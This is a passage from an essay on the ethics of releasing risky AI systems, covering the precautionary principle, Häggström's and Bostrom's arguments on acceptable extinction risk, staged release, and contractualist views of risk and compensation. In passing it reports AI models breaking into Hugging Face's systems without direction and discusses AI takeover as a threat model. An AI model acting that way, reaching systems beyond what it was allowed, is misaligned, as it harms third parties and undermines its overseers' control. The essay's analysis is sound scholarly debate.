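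In 1998, a group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists issued the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which the Science and Environmental Health Network publishes. The statement puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, not on the public. It also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be affected, and for considering all the alternatives, including not going ahead.

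Reversing the burden of proof requires proponents to show, to some standard, that an activity is safe before they begin. Critics often think this means a company must prove with certainty that its product is safe, which nobody can do, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that a misconception. Reversing the burden also weakens companies' motive to avoid looking for risks.

*Shifting the burden of proof*, a newsletter essay, applies this to AI. It criticizes the practice of treating a model as safe because outside auditors have found nothing wrong with it. Auditors usually have less money, expertise and access than the developer, so their failure to find a danger may only show that they couldn't look properly. The essay argues that developers should have to prove safety to a government body, as drug companies do, but acknowledges that nobody has a concrete idea of what evidence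 would show a model to be safe beyond reasonable doubt. The standard of proof therefore matters at least as much as who has to meet it, because a standard that no developer can meet amounts to a ban.

### Preparing for the worst case

The maximin rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it can be used without probabilities. It gives silly results if used everywhere. Suppose one option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the good outcome is 99 percent likely.

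The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he takes from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
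4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

A developer might have to decide whether to publish the weights of a model with extensive knowledge of virology. The first condition holds, since nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack. A pandemic is clearly unacceptable, and there is some evidence that the threat is credible. The second condition is the problem, because someone waiting for a vaccine that the model might help develop cares a great deal about gains above the minimum, and may not find that minimum acceptable at all.

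Steel makes a related criticism in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. When Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision is easy and many different rules would lead to the same choice. Gardiner's rule therefore gives little guidance in the ordinary, harder cases, where taking a precaution means giving something up. *There is no core to precaution* is more sceptical and argues that no single rule or formula can capture what precaution is.

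Even people who agree to focus on bad outcomes can reach opposite conclusions. Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Treating it with iron acetate will harm the animals that drink from it, which we can score as −5, while the death of the lake scores −12. The treatment may save the lake, or it may make no difference because the lake will recover anyway or die anyway. The worst case with treatment is a dead lake and sick animals, at −17, and the worst case without it is −12, so under maximin we should leave the lake alone. Minimax regret instead minimizes how far we could fall short of the best available outcome. Treating the lake needlessly falls short by 5, and failing to treat a lake we could have saved falls short by 7, so under this rule we should treat it. The two rules conflict in the same way over an AI model that might either help to cure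 a disease or help to spread one.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a separate principle for the largest harms. He holds that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case, and he gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and uncertainty is different from risk. Only the last is a reason to depart from cost-benefit analysis, since the other two are reasons to do the analysis properly and act on it.

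### When the precaution is dangerous too

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of the stronger versions of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls them "literally paralyzing", because every course of action carries some risk, including doing nothing. Someone who followed such a principle faithfully could neither allow a new drug nor ban it. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, however, Sunstein describes the milder form in the Rio Declaration as quite sensible.

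In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They feared meltdowns and radioactive waste, and they helped make nuclear power slow and expensive to build. Aaronson argues that the world burned more fossil fuels as a result, which made climate change worse. Whether or not the activists deserve that much of the blame, their precaution also harmed people.

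Steel sets out the objection as a dilemma. If the principle only means that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, it is true but trivial. If it means that any plausible serious danger calls for precaution, it is incoherent, because the precaution may be dangerous too. He considers several replies and finds them inadequate:

- Act only on dangers with a set amount of evidence behind them. This fails when the evidence for the precaution's own harms reaches the same level.
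- Consider only the danger at hand, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics against infection. This leaves out the resistant bacteria that the antibiotics may encourage.
- Appeal to the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. This doesn't help a regulator, because imposing a regulation is also an act.

The last reply is better when a developer is deciding for itself. A company that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk, while a company that withholds it usually only fails to help them. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, a developer should sometimes be more cautious than the law could reasonably require.

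Steel proposes proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution does not also imply that we should reject it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

A rule that bans anything that could possibly cause many deaths would forbid both releasing and withholding a model that helps with drug research, since either could possibly cause many deaths. A narrower version applies only when there is some scientific evidence of how the deaths would come about. Such evidence exists for a model that helps novices with virology. Comparable evidence that many people would die if the developer hosted the model and didn't publish its weights is harder to find. The narrower rule can therefore support hosting without contradicting itself. It gives much weaker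 support to keeping the model from vaccine researchers, since that might well cause deaths.

In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson proves that two plausible versions of the principle are difficult to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends earlier results of this kind to cases where nobody has good probabilities, which defenders of precaution had hoped would be exempt. Both papers concern precaution as an exact rule for choosing between options, so they count less against the idea that developers should produce evidence first or start with a small release.

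### The taxi driver at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes the most direct argument about a particular AI release. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members. The bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Anyone sane would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

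Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. The benefit would be a useful product for millions of people, and the danger was an AI that might try to take control from humans and perhaps kill them all. He notes three differences: nobody had a reliable probability for the AI disaster, the stakes were vastly greater on both sides, and the driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström thinks all three gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had. The second supports this less clearly than he suggests, because GPT-5's potential benefit was also far greater than five minutes saved.

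He doesn't demand zero risk. If the chance that GPT-5 would end civilisation were 10⁻³⁰, nobody should care. Crossing a street is probably more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. So the acceptable level of risk must be above 10⁻³⁰, but how far above still has to be settled.

One in a million sounds low, but with eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

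8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he declines to base a prohibition on the calculation, because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Blaise Pascal used the same reasoning to argue that even a small chance of eternal happiness was worth any earthly sacrifice. Anyone who always accepts such reasoning can be persuaded to do almost anything by a large enough promise or threat. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. With the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people on Earth, the same one-in-a-million risk gives ten billion expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy for counting them but thinks it a detour, since the people alive now are reason enough to worry.

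A toll of 8,000 expected deaths, divided among the world's roughly 8 billion people, is a one-in-a-million chance of death for each person. For someone with 40 years left to live, that shortens expected life by about 21 minutes. Many users of GPT-5 have surely saved more time than that by using it, but people who never use it bear the same risk and may get nothing in return.

Häggström's conclusion depends more on who has to supply the evidence than on the arithmetic. He believes the danger from continued AI development is well into double-digit percentages, and says developers who disagree should have to show, before deployment, that the risk is small. His figure is a judgement about the whole course of AI development, so we can't infer from it how much of the danger came from GPT-5.

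He finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but the report on the question still called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 similarly concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that more research was needed. The test and the release both went ahead. The people in charge in 1945 did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire.

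OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month Häggström wrote, and the release did not cause human extinction. That outcome is very weak evidence about how risky the decision was, because even if the chance of extinction had been 2 percent, we would still have had a 98 percent chance of surviving.

### The Faust parameter

The 2 percent figure comes from Aaronson, who admits that his own "Faust parameter" might be that high. He defines this as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

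Häggström presents this as a limit for AI development as a whole, meaning that Aaronson doesn't consider a chance of extinction below 2 percent a good enough reason to stop. The original definition is narrower and describes a risk that someone would accept once, in exchange for an extraordinary prize. A company that releases a somewhat better chatbot isn't offering such a prize, so it can't use the 2 percent figure to justify the release.

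Using 2 percent as a limit for each release would be a worse mistake, as Häggström warns, because the risks accumulate. If each release carries a 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ.

| Releases at 2 percent each | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13% |

After 35 independent releases, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. Five companies would together reach that point by releasing seven models each, even if none of them ever exceeded the limit.

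The risks aren't independent, as a developer might object. If GPT-5 proves harmless, a very similar successor is probably harmless too, so its risk should be lower. But the rule has the same problem even when the estimates account for this. Suppose a company updates its estimate after every release, using everything it has learned, and releases the next model whenever the new estimate is 2 percent or less. If the models keep getting more capable and the updated estimate is 2 percent each time, the table still applies.

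A limit therefore has to cover the whole series. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2 percent, the developers would have to hold each one to about 0.058 percent, or one in 1,700. They would have to agree on how to divide the 2 percent among themselves. Someone would also have to measure such small probabilities, but the reason for turning to precaution was that nobody can.

### Lives lost by waiting

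The paralysis objection is especially strong for AI because AI may save lives. If a system would speed up medical research, some people will die during any delay who would otherwise have lived. Anyone who defends the delay as a precaution has to explain why these deaths count for less than the deaths a release might cause.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that delaying a system by a year costs six million lives, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by

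6,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00075,

or 0.075 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 1 percent to 0.925 percent would be enough. This makes delay look like a bargain if the danger is anywhere near what Häggström believes. But if the risk is one in a million, even removing it completely saves only 8,000 expected lives, and on these figures that justifies a delay of less than twelve hours.

So people who agree about ethics can still disagree about delay because they have different estimates of the risk and of how much a year's work would reduce it. They may also disagree about the six million figure, which would be far too high for a year's delay to an ordinary chatbot but could be too low for a system that transformed medicine.

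Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, discusses the second kind of system. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities, and Bostrom is best known for warning about its dangers. He now compares the decision to build it with that of a patient with severe heart disease, who must choose whether and when to have a risky operation. He thinks this comparison is better than the one others make with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically.

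His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, with probability x, everybody dies at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

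Besides launching now or never, people could wait while researchers make the system safer, so Bostrom also works out how long they should wait. Each year of waiting exposes everyone to the ordinary risk of death, about 2.5 percent, but reduces the chance that the launch goes wrong. People should wait as long as that reduction outweighs the ordinary risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, then by his formula they should launch once the chance of extinction is about 19 percent or lower. That means waiting about nine years if the chance starts at 50 percent, and about eight months if it starts at 20 percent. If safety work instead halves the danger each year, the threshold drops to about 3.4 percent.

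Bostrom adds that people who are averse to risk should favor a later launch, and those who expect a much better life afterwards should favor an earlier one. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": researchers would probably learn fastest once they had the finished system to study, so a pause of months or a few years at that stage might achieve more than a longer one earlier.

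He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes, and a government strong enough to enforce a pause might become oppressive. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse another when it mattered. He says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was appalled, partly because Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom's own earlier work made those generations central to the subject, and many people alive today care about them. Excluding them makes a large difference. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors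 who valued their own survival should accept even greater risks.

Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would think it mad to ask what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some risk aversion, using a typical value from studies in health economics. But by the standard formula, this lowers the threshold in the simplest model only from 97 percent to about 93 percent, and it seems unlikely that many people would accept that risk. Häggström's remaining substantive objection is that Bostrom leaves out consent, which matters because a surgeon normally asks the patient before operating.

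He also suspects that the restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions if anyone objects. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly worried that people would quote the calculation as a general argument for going faster. The reply was that the restricted view isn't correct overall, but is worth working out because it may be part of a more complex view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but people will probably quote the 97 percent figure more often than its qualifications.

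The argument has a more basic limit here, because almost all of its tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop from 97 percent to 33 percent. If an ordinary frontier release added a month to everyone's life expectancy, which is a generous assumption, the same formula would give a threshold of about 0.2 percent. A developer can't use the possible benefits of superintelligence to justify releasing this year's model unless it can show that the release is a necessary step towards superintelligence.

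### Precaution short of a ban

Much of the useful advice in the literature on precaution concerns options between releasing a system and withholding it. People debating delay tend to assume that a developer has only those two choices.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the option of preventing it later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor may buy land with gold under it even though mining would lose money today, because owning the land lets them mine it later. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) contrasts two attitudes, "wait and learn" and "act, then learn". With climate change, a government that waits for better evidence may find that it can no longer prevent the damage, so it should spend something now to keep its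 choices open. Sunstein also warns that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since lost time can't be recovered. The option to prevent a harm later can also cost more than it is worth.

A developer that hosts a model for a year before deciding whether to publish its weights keeps the option to publish if nothing alarming turns up, whereas it can't recall published weights if a danger appears later. The drawback is that, during that year, users depend on the company and outside researchers can't examine the weights. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the year will reveal a serious danger. Hosting first is then worthwhile if a tenth of the harm prevented by withholding the weights exceeds the benefits lost by waiting, which seems very likely when the harm is a pandemic and much less likely when it is a modest increase in spam.

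Staged release applies the same idea to hosted models. A developer might release a model to a few vetted partners, then to paying customers, and finally to everyone, pausing after each stage to review what happened. This works best against misuse, because a smaller group of users probably contains fewer people who want to hurt someone. It is less effective against harm that a model causes on its own. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July when they had no outside users, which should have been the safest stage. The early stages therefore need limits on what a model can reach as well as on who can use it.

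Small steps also produce evidence. Randall argues that a good remedy should protect people from a threat and help us learn more about it. The more likely a remedy is to generate knowledge, the less evidence we need before adopting it. That favours staged release over a permanent ban, from which we would learn almost nothing about how people use the system. It also means that a developer can't refuse to start small on the ground that the danger is unproven, because starting small is partly a way to find out whether it is real.

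Safety testing works as a precaution only if the results influence the next decision. In one of Bostrom's models, developers choose a policy of launching sooner if the system keeps passing safety tests and later if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. The tests are crude, and a system fails each one with a probability equal to its chance of causing catastrophe. If the results are independent and nobody improves the system between tests, a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass three in a row about half the time, and one with a 10 percent chance would do so about 73 percent of the time. A run of passes can help rule out an obviously terrible system, but it can't show that a system is safe enough for eight billion people, even if the tests work as the model assumes.

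Toxicologists have long dealt with weak evidence by adding a margin. They take the dose of a substance that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to get a dose they treat as acceptable for people. The number is a default that they can replace when they know more, not an exact measure of how much more sensitive people are. An AI developer could likewise assume that a model is somewhat more capable than its tests suggest and apply the safeguards for the higher level until there is good evidence that the model doesn't need them. Nobody yet knows how large this margin should be.

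Some critics think general precautions are the wrong way to regulate AI. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators would manage the risks of large language models better by making rules for specific applications. Such rules would have been enough for Grok, where the harm came from one narrow use that the company could have blocked. They are much less promising for a model whose weights are already public, since regulators would have to find each dangerous user separately. The case for general precaution is strongest where application-specific rules would come too late.

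Staged release can also become a ban in practice if decision-makers keep delaying the next stage. Bostrom compares those who find a reason each day to put off a launch to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Developers face the opposite temptation, to treat each stage as a formality and move on whatever the results. They can guard against both by writing down beforehand which results would allow the next stage, which would stop it, and when they will decide.

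## Justifying a risk to each person who bears it

A developer can release a model in careful stages, with written conditions for each, without ever asking for the consent of the people it puts at risk. In *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, Green (2023) points out that patients sign a consent form before an operation and that the buyer of a self-driving car signs papers that protect its manufacturer, but that nobody asks the pedestrians whom the car might hit.

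### Consent from everyone

A patient gives informed consent by agreeing to a treatment after learning its risks, while free to refuse. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that Sam Altman would need the same kind of consent before risking anyone's life with a new model. But a patient can block a treatment by refusing it, and when a project affects enough people, somebody will almost certainly refuse. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing a particular release, independently of everyone else. Among eight billion people, we would expect eight refusals, and the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.03 percent.

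If every person affected could veto a project, almost no large project could go ahead. Häggström points out that this would end the kind of technological progress that has made the world richer. Requiring agreement from only 99 percent of the people affected would still leave 80 million people exposed against their will. Häggström cites Hansson's view that this shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

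Vetoes would also protect some people at the expense of others. A man who fears an engineered pandemic could block the release of a model that might help discover a drug a woman needs, and she would have no veto over his refusal. Developers would also struggle to inform anybody properly when they don't know how likely the worst outcomes are.

Individual consent is still the right standard when the people affected are few and easy to find. Someone who wants to put a colleague in a sexual picture can ask her. Security firms get a client's written permission before they attack its systems, and a developer that wants to test a model's hacking skills on a live network can do the same. The standard is difficult to apply to risks that spread over whole populations, such as a slightly higher chance of a pandemic.

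Developers can't easily justify those risks by saying that people tacitly agreed to them when they used AI and carried on as normal. Tacit consent is only meaningful if people can refuse, and nobody can move out of range of a virus. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, distinguish tacit consent from explicit consent and from hypothetical consent, which people would give under suitable conditions. Hypothetical consent looks more promising, because a developer can ask what people would have reason to accept without contacting all of them.

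### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The best-developed theory of this kind is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On his view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. The objector can be imaginary, because we consider the reasons that anyone in a given position would normally have. For example, a person who lives under a flight path would normally want to avoid injury.

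Contractualism avoids the problem of vetoes because only reasonable rejections count. Endörfer sets out two rules for deciding which rejections are reasonable. The individualist restriction allows objections only on behalf of single people, so nobody can add up the complaints of a group. Under the greater burden principle, you cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

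Scanlon's best-known example, which Steuwer (2021) retells in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, shows how the rules work together. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to rescue him is to interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of people watching a World Cup match. Jones's complaint against being left there is far stronger than any one viewer's complaint against missing part of the match, and the viewers can't combine their complaints. So we have to rescue Jones, however many people are watching.

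A developer therefore can't justify a grave injury to one person by adding up small conveniences for a hundred million users. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would allow this if there were enough users. But Jones is certain to suffer, while a release exposes most third parties to only a small chance of harm, and contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint this risk gives them.

### Before and after the debris falls

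Kumar uses the case of Jeb, a farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris falling from a plane, to test how contractualism should treat risk. When we assess the risk before the accident, should we compare the passengers' interest in flying with the loss of an arm, or with a one-in-a-million chance of losing one?

Kumar and the philosophers Aaron James and Johann Frick take the ex ante view, which judges a principle by each person's prospects beforehand. Everyone under a flight path has a complaint against a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury, but it is a weak one because most of us accept similar risks when we cycle to work. Passengers would definitely lose something valuable if planes stayed on the ground, so people like Jeb can't reasonably reject air travel.

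Frick supports the ex ante view with an argument that starts from a single person. Suppose a vaccine prevents an illness that causes a two-month limp, but has a one-in-four-million chance of killing the patient. If there were only one patient, it would be sensible to vaccinate her. A second patient in the same position doesn't change that, and neither does a third. If we vaccinate forty million people this way, we should expect ten deaths, yet the next vaccination never became wrong at any point.

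This argument justifies risks to users much better than risks to third parties. Each patient gets the protection along with the risk, whereas Jeb gets only the risk, so putting him under a flight path would not be for his own good. Ex ante contractualists can still argue that his complaint is small, but not that he would have chosen the risk for himself.

Sophia Reibetanz defends the ex post view. She argues that if we know a principle will cause somebody to lose an arm, we should treat that person as having a complaint "based on the full magnitude of the harm", even if we can't tell who it will be. Going without air travel would not be as bad for any passenger as losing an arm. The future victim can therefore reject a principle that permits air travel, at least if nobody offers compensation.

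Elizabeth Ashford worries that this would prohibit far too much. Building sites and ordinary speed limits also lead to deaths, and it would be extremely burdensome to avoid everything that carries a remote risk to people who don't benefit from it. Endörfer replies that the ex post view gives full weight only to foreseeable harms, meaning here those almost certain to happen to someone, which exempts a man making toast but not an airline.

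Suppose an AI agent saves each of a hundred million users two hours a week. Occasionally it corrupts another organisation's records, which gives each of ten million hospital patients who never use it a one-in-a-million chance of permanent injury from a wrong dose. On the ex ante view, each patient can complain of a tiny risk, while each user would lose two hours a week if the developer withdrew the agent. This view permits the agent if nobody can make it safer. On the ex post view, somebody will almost certainly suffer a permanent injury, and no user would lose anything comparable. This view prohibits the agent unless the victims receive enough compensation, even with a billion users.

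The ex post verdict changes if the agent also prevents serious injuries. Suppose it catches prescribing mistakes that would have permanently injured fifty other patients. Someone will then suffer a grave injury whether or not the developer releases it, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal. Many contractualists, though not all, would break the tie by counting the people injured on each side, which would make releasing the agent permissible. Life-saving medical systems are thus easier to justify on the ex post view than systems that only save people time.

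But a developer can't use the medical benefit to justify everything else the agent does. James uses the example of ambulances, which we allow to break traffic rules although they sometimes hit people. Endörfer adds that we wouldn't let an ambulance run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold. If the agent has access to other organisations' records for users' errands but doesn't need it to check prescriptions, the developer has to justify that access separately.

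### Doomed and luckless victims

Steuwer defends a version of the ex ante view that depends on why we don't know who the victim will be. He uses a series of cases, most of them from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In each case, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government can stop it in two ways. If it uses the first, Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, will lose his leg. The second endangers forty million Californians, and how it endangers them varies from case to case.

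| Case | The danger in California | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one person with a certain genetic predisposition | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | A random roulette wheel selects one person to die | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | Each person has a separate 1 in 40 million chance of death | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | There is a 1 in 40 million chance that everyone dies | 0.0000025% | 1 |

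As far as the government knows, each Californian has a one-in-forty-million chance of dying in all four cases. But in Dust, one of them is already certain to die, though the government doesn't know who. Steuwer therefore gives that person's complaint full weight, and it outweighs Bob's. The victim in Wheel is only unlucky, because before the wheel spins, she is as likely to survive as anyone else. In Wheel, Guns and Gas, nobody in California has a complaint as strong as Bob's, so Steuwer would allow the government to save his leg.

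This seems harsh, since a Californian will certainly die in Wheel. Steuwer supports the distinction with a story, which may not be true, about a wartime air base in the Pacific where pilots had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half would have flown one-way missions with extra bombs and the other half would have stayed behind, doubling the overall chance of survival. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that the plan would have sent particular men to certain death.

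AI systems can doom people in this sense, because a model's flaws exist before anyone uses it. Suppose a hospital program always misreads scans from people with a rare anatomical variation. If the hospital relies on it, those patients are certain to get a wrong result. The developer can't say that the risk is one in a million for everybody just because it doesn't know who has the variation. Steuwer's view thus gives developers a reason to investigate which people a system fails, as well as how often it fails.

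He also has an objection to the ex post view. Suppose a pollutant in California's water will make every resident lose a little finger, and the only remedy carries an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death for each of them. If the state decides for everyone, it can expect a death, so the ex post view might prohibit the remedy. But if Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance of a death there is only about 1 percent, and the county may go ahead. Every county could reason the same way. The remedy would then be wrong if the state used it but permissible if all the counties did, though each person would face the same risk.

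A developer could exploit this by dividing the ten million hospital patients into a hundred regions and releasing the agent in each one separately. The chance of an injury in any one region would be about 10 percent, so the developer could tell each region to expect no injury. This would be a poor defence because contractualists judge general principles, and a principle that lets developers release the agent region by region will lead to an injury just as surely as one that lets them release it everywhere at once. This reply considerably weakens Steuwer's objection, but it leaves open how broadly to describe the principle.

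Steuwer's last case, Gas, is the closest to an engineered pandemic. Because all the Californians live or die together, the person who ends up worst off has the same prospects as everyone else. On both the ex ante and ex post views, each person therefore has only a very weak complaint. Neither view allows us to add those complaints up, so on both we should spare Bob's leg and accept a small chance of forty million deaths. A theory of what we owe to each person separately is not enough for the very largest risks, and Steuwer concedes that with enough expected victims we may have to depart from contractualism, just as most people think rights can give way to prevent a catastrophe.

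If the probability of a shared disaster is high, there is no need to add up different people's complaints. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He also said that the risk from present models is low. If a single release carried a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, each person would have a very strong complaint on either view. Only someone with a comparable stake, such as a patient who would die without the system, could answer that complaint.

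### A dollar for an arm

Kumar doesn't think the small size of the risk is enough to justify air travel to people like Jeb. He says a principle permitting commercial flights should also require due care and give anyone who gets hurt a claim to compensation. As the philosopher Yunmeng Cai argues, people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would produce a similar benefit.

This makes the ex ante view stricter than it first seems. Even if each woman with a photograph online had only a small chance of being targeted by Grok's users, she could reject a principle that let xAI keep accepting requests to undress people in images.

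Compensation also improves Jeb's prospects, so if the airline can afford it, he can reject flights without compensation in favour of flights with it. Endörfer objects that the ex ante view can't explain why Jeb should get the money after he loses his arm.

Suppose a million dollars would fully make up for the injury. (Endörfer uses half a million, but the reasoning is the same.) The airline could promise a million dollars to anyone whom debris injures. Or it could give each of the ten million people under the flight paths

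1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 dollar

now, and nothing later. Both schemes cost ten million dollars on average. Both are worth one dollar to each person beforehand, if that person cares only about average gains and losses. If the airline raised its immediate payment to two dollars, such a person would prefer it. The ex ante view then can't object when the airline tells Jeb, who is now missing an arm, that it has already paid him. Endörfer calls this callous.

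Ex ante contractualists could say that we have a separate duty to help Jeb because he is badly injured and we can help him cheaply. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty only requires us to stop the bleeding and drive him to hospital, we leave him much worse off than he could be. If it requires us to do as much for him as a million dollars would, the ex post view would permit air travel too, so the ex ante view would lose its main advantage, which is that it prohibits less.

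Another reply is that people fear ending up like Jeb and would rather have insurance than a dollar. Many would, but the airline could offer them more, and at some price nearly everyone would give up insurance against a one-in-a-million accident. The larger payments might cost the airline more in total than paying the victims, but Endörfer points out that contractualists can't appeal to the total, because they don't add up different people's burdens. If ten million passengers share the extra cost, each pays little. Paying people both before and after the accident doesn't help either, since the airline could always offer a slightly larger sum beforehand in exchange for the later payment.

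Endörfer would consider the result callous even if Jeb had chosen the early payment. That seems too strong. If the airline had explained both schemes and Jeb had knowingly taken the payment, he would have less to complain about, much like someone who declines to insure his house. But the airline never offered him a choice, and it is worse to refuse him help because a hypothetical, perfectly calm person in his position would have taken two dollars.

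Developers argue similarly when they answer complaints about particular harms by saying that AI will benefit everyone. Cheaper software and better medicine may well be worth more than a dollar to each of us. But we receive these benefits whether or not the system harms us, so a woman who loses her job over a fake sexual picture gets no more of them than her neighbour does.

### Paying victims in full

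The ex post view easily explains why Jeb should get the million dollars. His complaint is the loss of an arm, and the airline has to reduce that loss until it is no worse than what passengers would give up without air travel. In the simplest case this means full compensation, which Nozick defined as leaving the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. If full compensation is guaranteed, even the ex post view permits air travel, so Endörfer thinks Ashford's worry is much less serious than it looks.

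He doesn't think money can make everything permissible. Someone may not load five bullets into a six-chambered gun, fire at a stranger's legs and then pay for the treatment. People can reject a principle that allows this because of what the conduct expresses about them, however much or little it harms them. The same applies to stigmatising or discriminatory conduct. It also applies to the Grok images, since a company that undressed women in images without their consent and then paid each of them generously would still have treated them with contempt. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was different, because nobody directed the models at Hugging Face. Paying for the clean-up and the lost time could do a good deal to meet Hugging Face's complaint.

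If very large numbers of people are hurt, or only a few people have to pay, full compensation may also burden those who pay so heavily that they too have a strong reason to reject the arrangement. Endörfer says that the ex post view will then tend to favour prohibition. A developer that can't insure against a catastrophe, a problem Anthropic has raised with its investors, can't guarantee full compensation for the largest harms, so it has to justify the risk of those harms without relying on that compensation.

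Compensation may not justify a risk when victims can't trace their harm to an AI system. Suppose criminals use a model to write convincing fraudulent messages, and only one victim in five can prove that AI was involved. On the ex ante view, a promise to pay every proven claim improves everyone's prospects by a fifth as much as full payment would. On the ex post view, the promise can't justify the release to the other four victims, because their complaints are as strong as they would be without it.

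The moral condition is that the victims receive compensation, and it doesn't much matter to them who pays. (How the law assigns liability and who should insure against it are separate matters.) If the only difficulty is that nobody can tell which company's model a criminal used, all the developers could contribute to a common fund that compensates victims without establishing whose model it was. But the people running the fund can't identify a victim who doesn't know that AI had anything to do with the loss. For harm like that, a developer can offer only prevention or benefits comparable to what the victims will lose.

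Suppose the debris had killed Jeb, so that no payment could make up for his loss, and no passenger stood to lose anything nearly as important. The ex post view would then prohibit flying over his land without some special justification. Endörfer accepts this and suggests that perhaps we shouldn't route planes over residential areas or set speed limits that are almost certain to kill people. Many readers will find the view too demanding. He answers that the alternative lets us put others in situations we expect to kill some of them, for the sake of goods that matter much less.

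In the extreme case, a disaster would leave no victims to compensate and no company to pay them. An offer of compensation would then be worthless, so a developer could not use it to help justify the risk. The justification has to rest on how small the risk is, what each person stands to gain, and who made the decision.

### Elections and legislation

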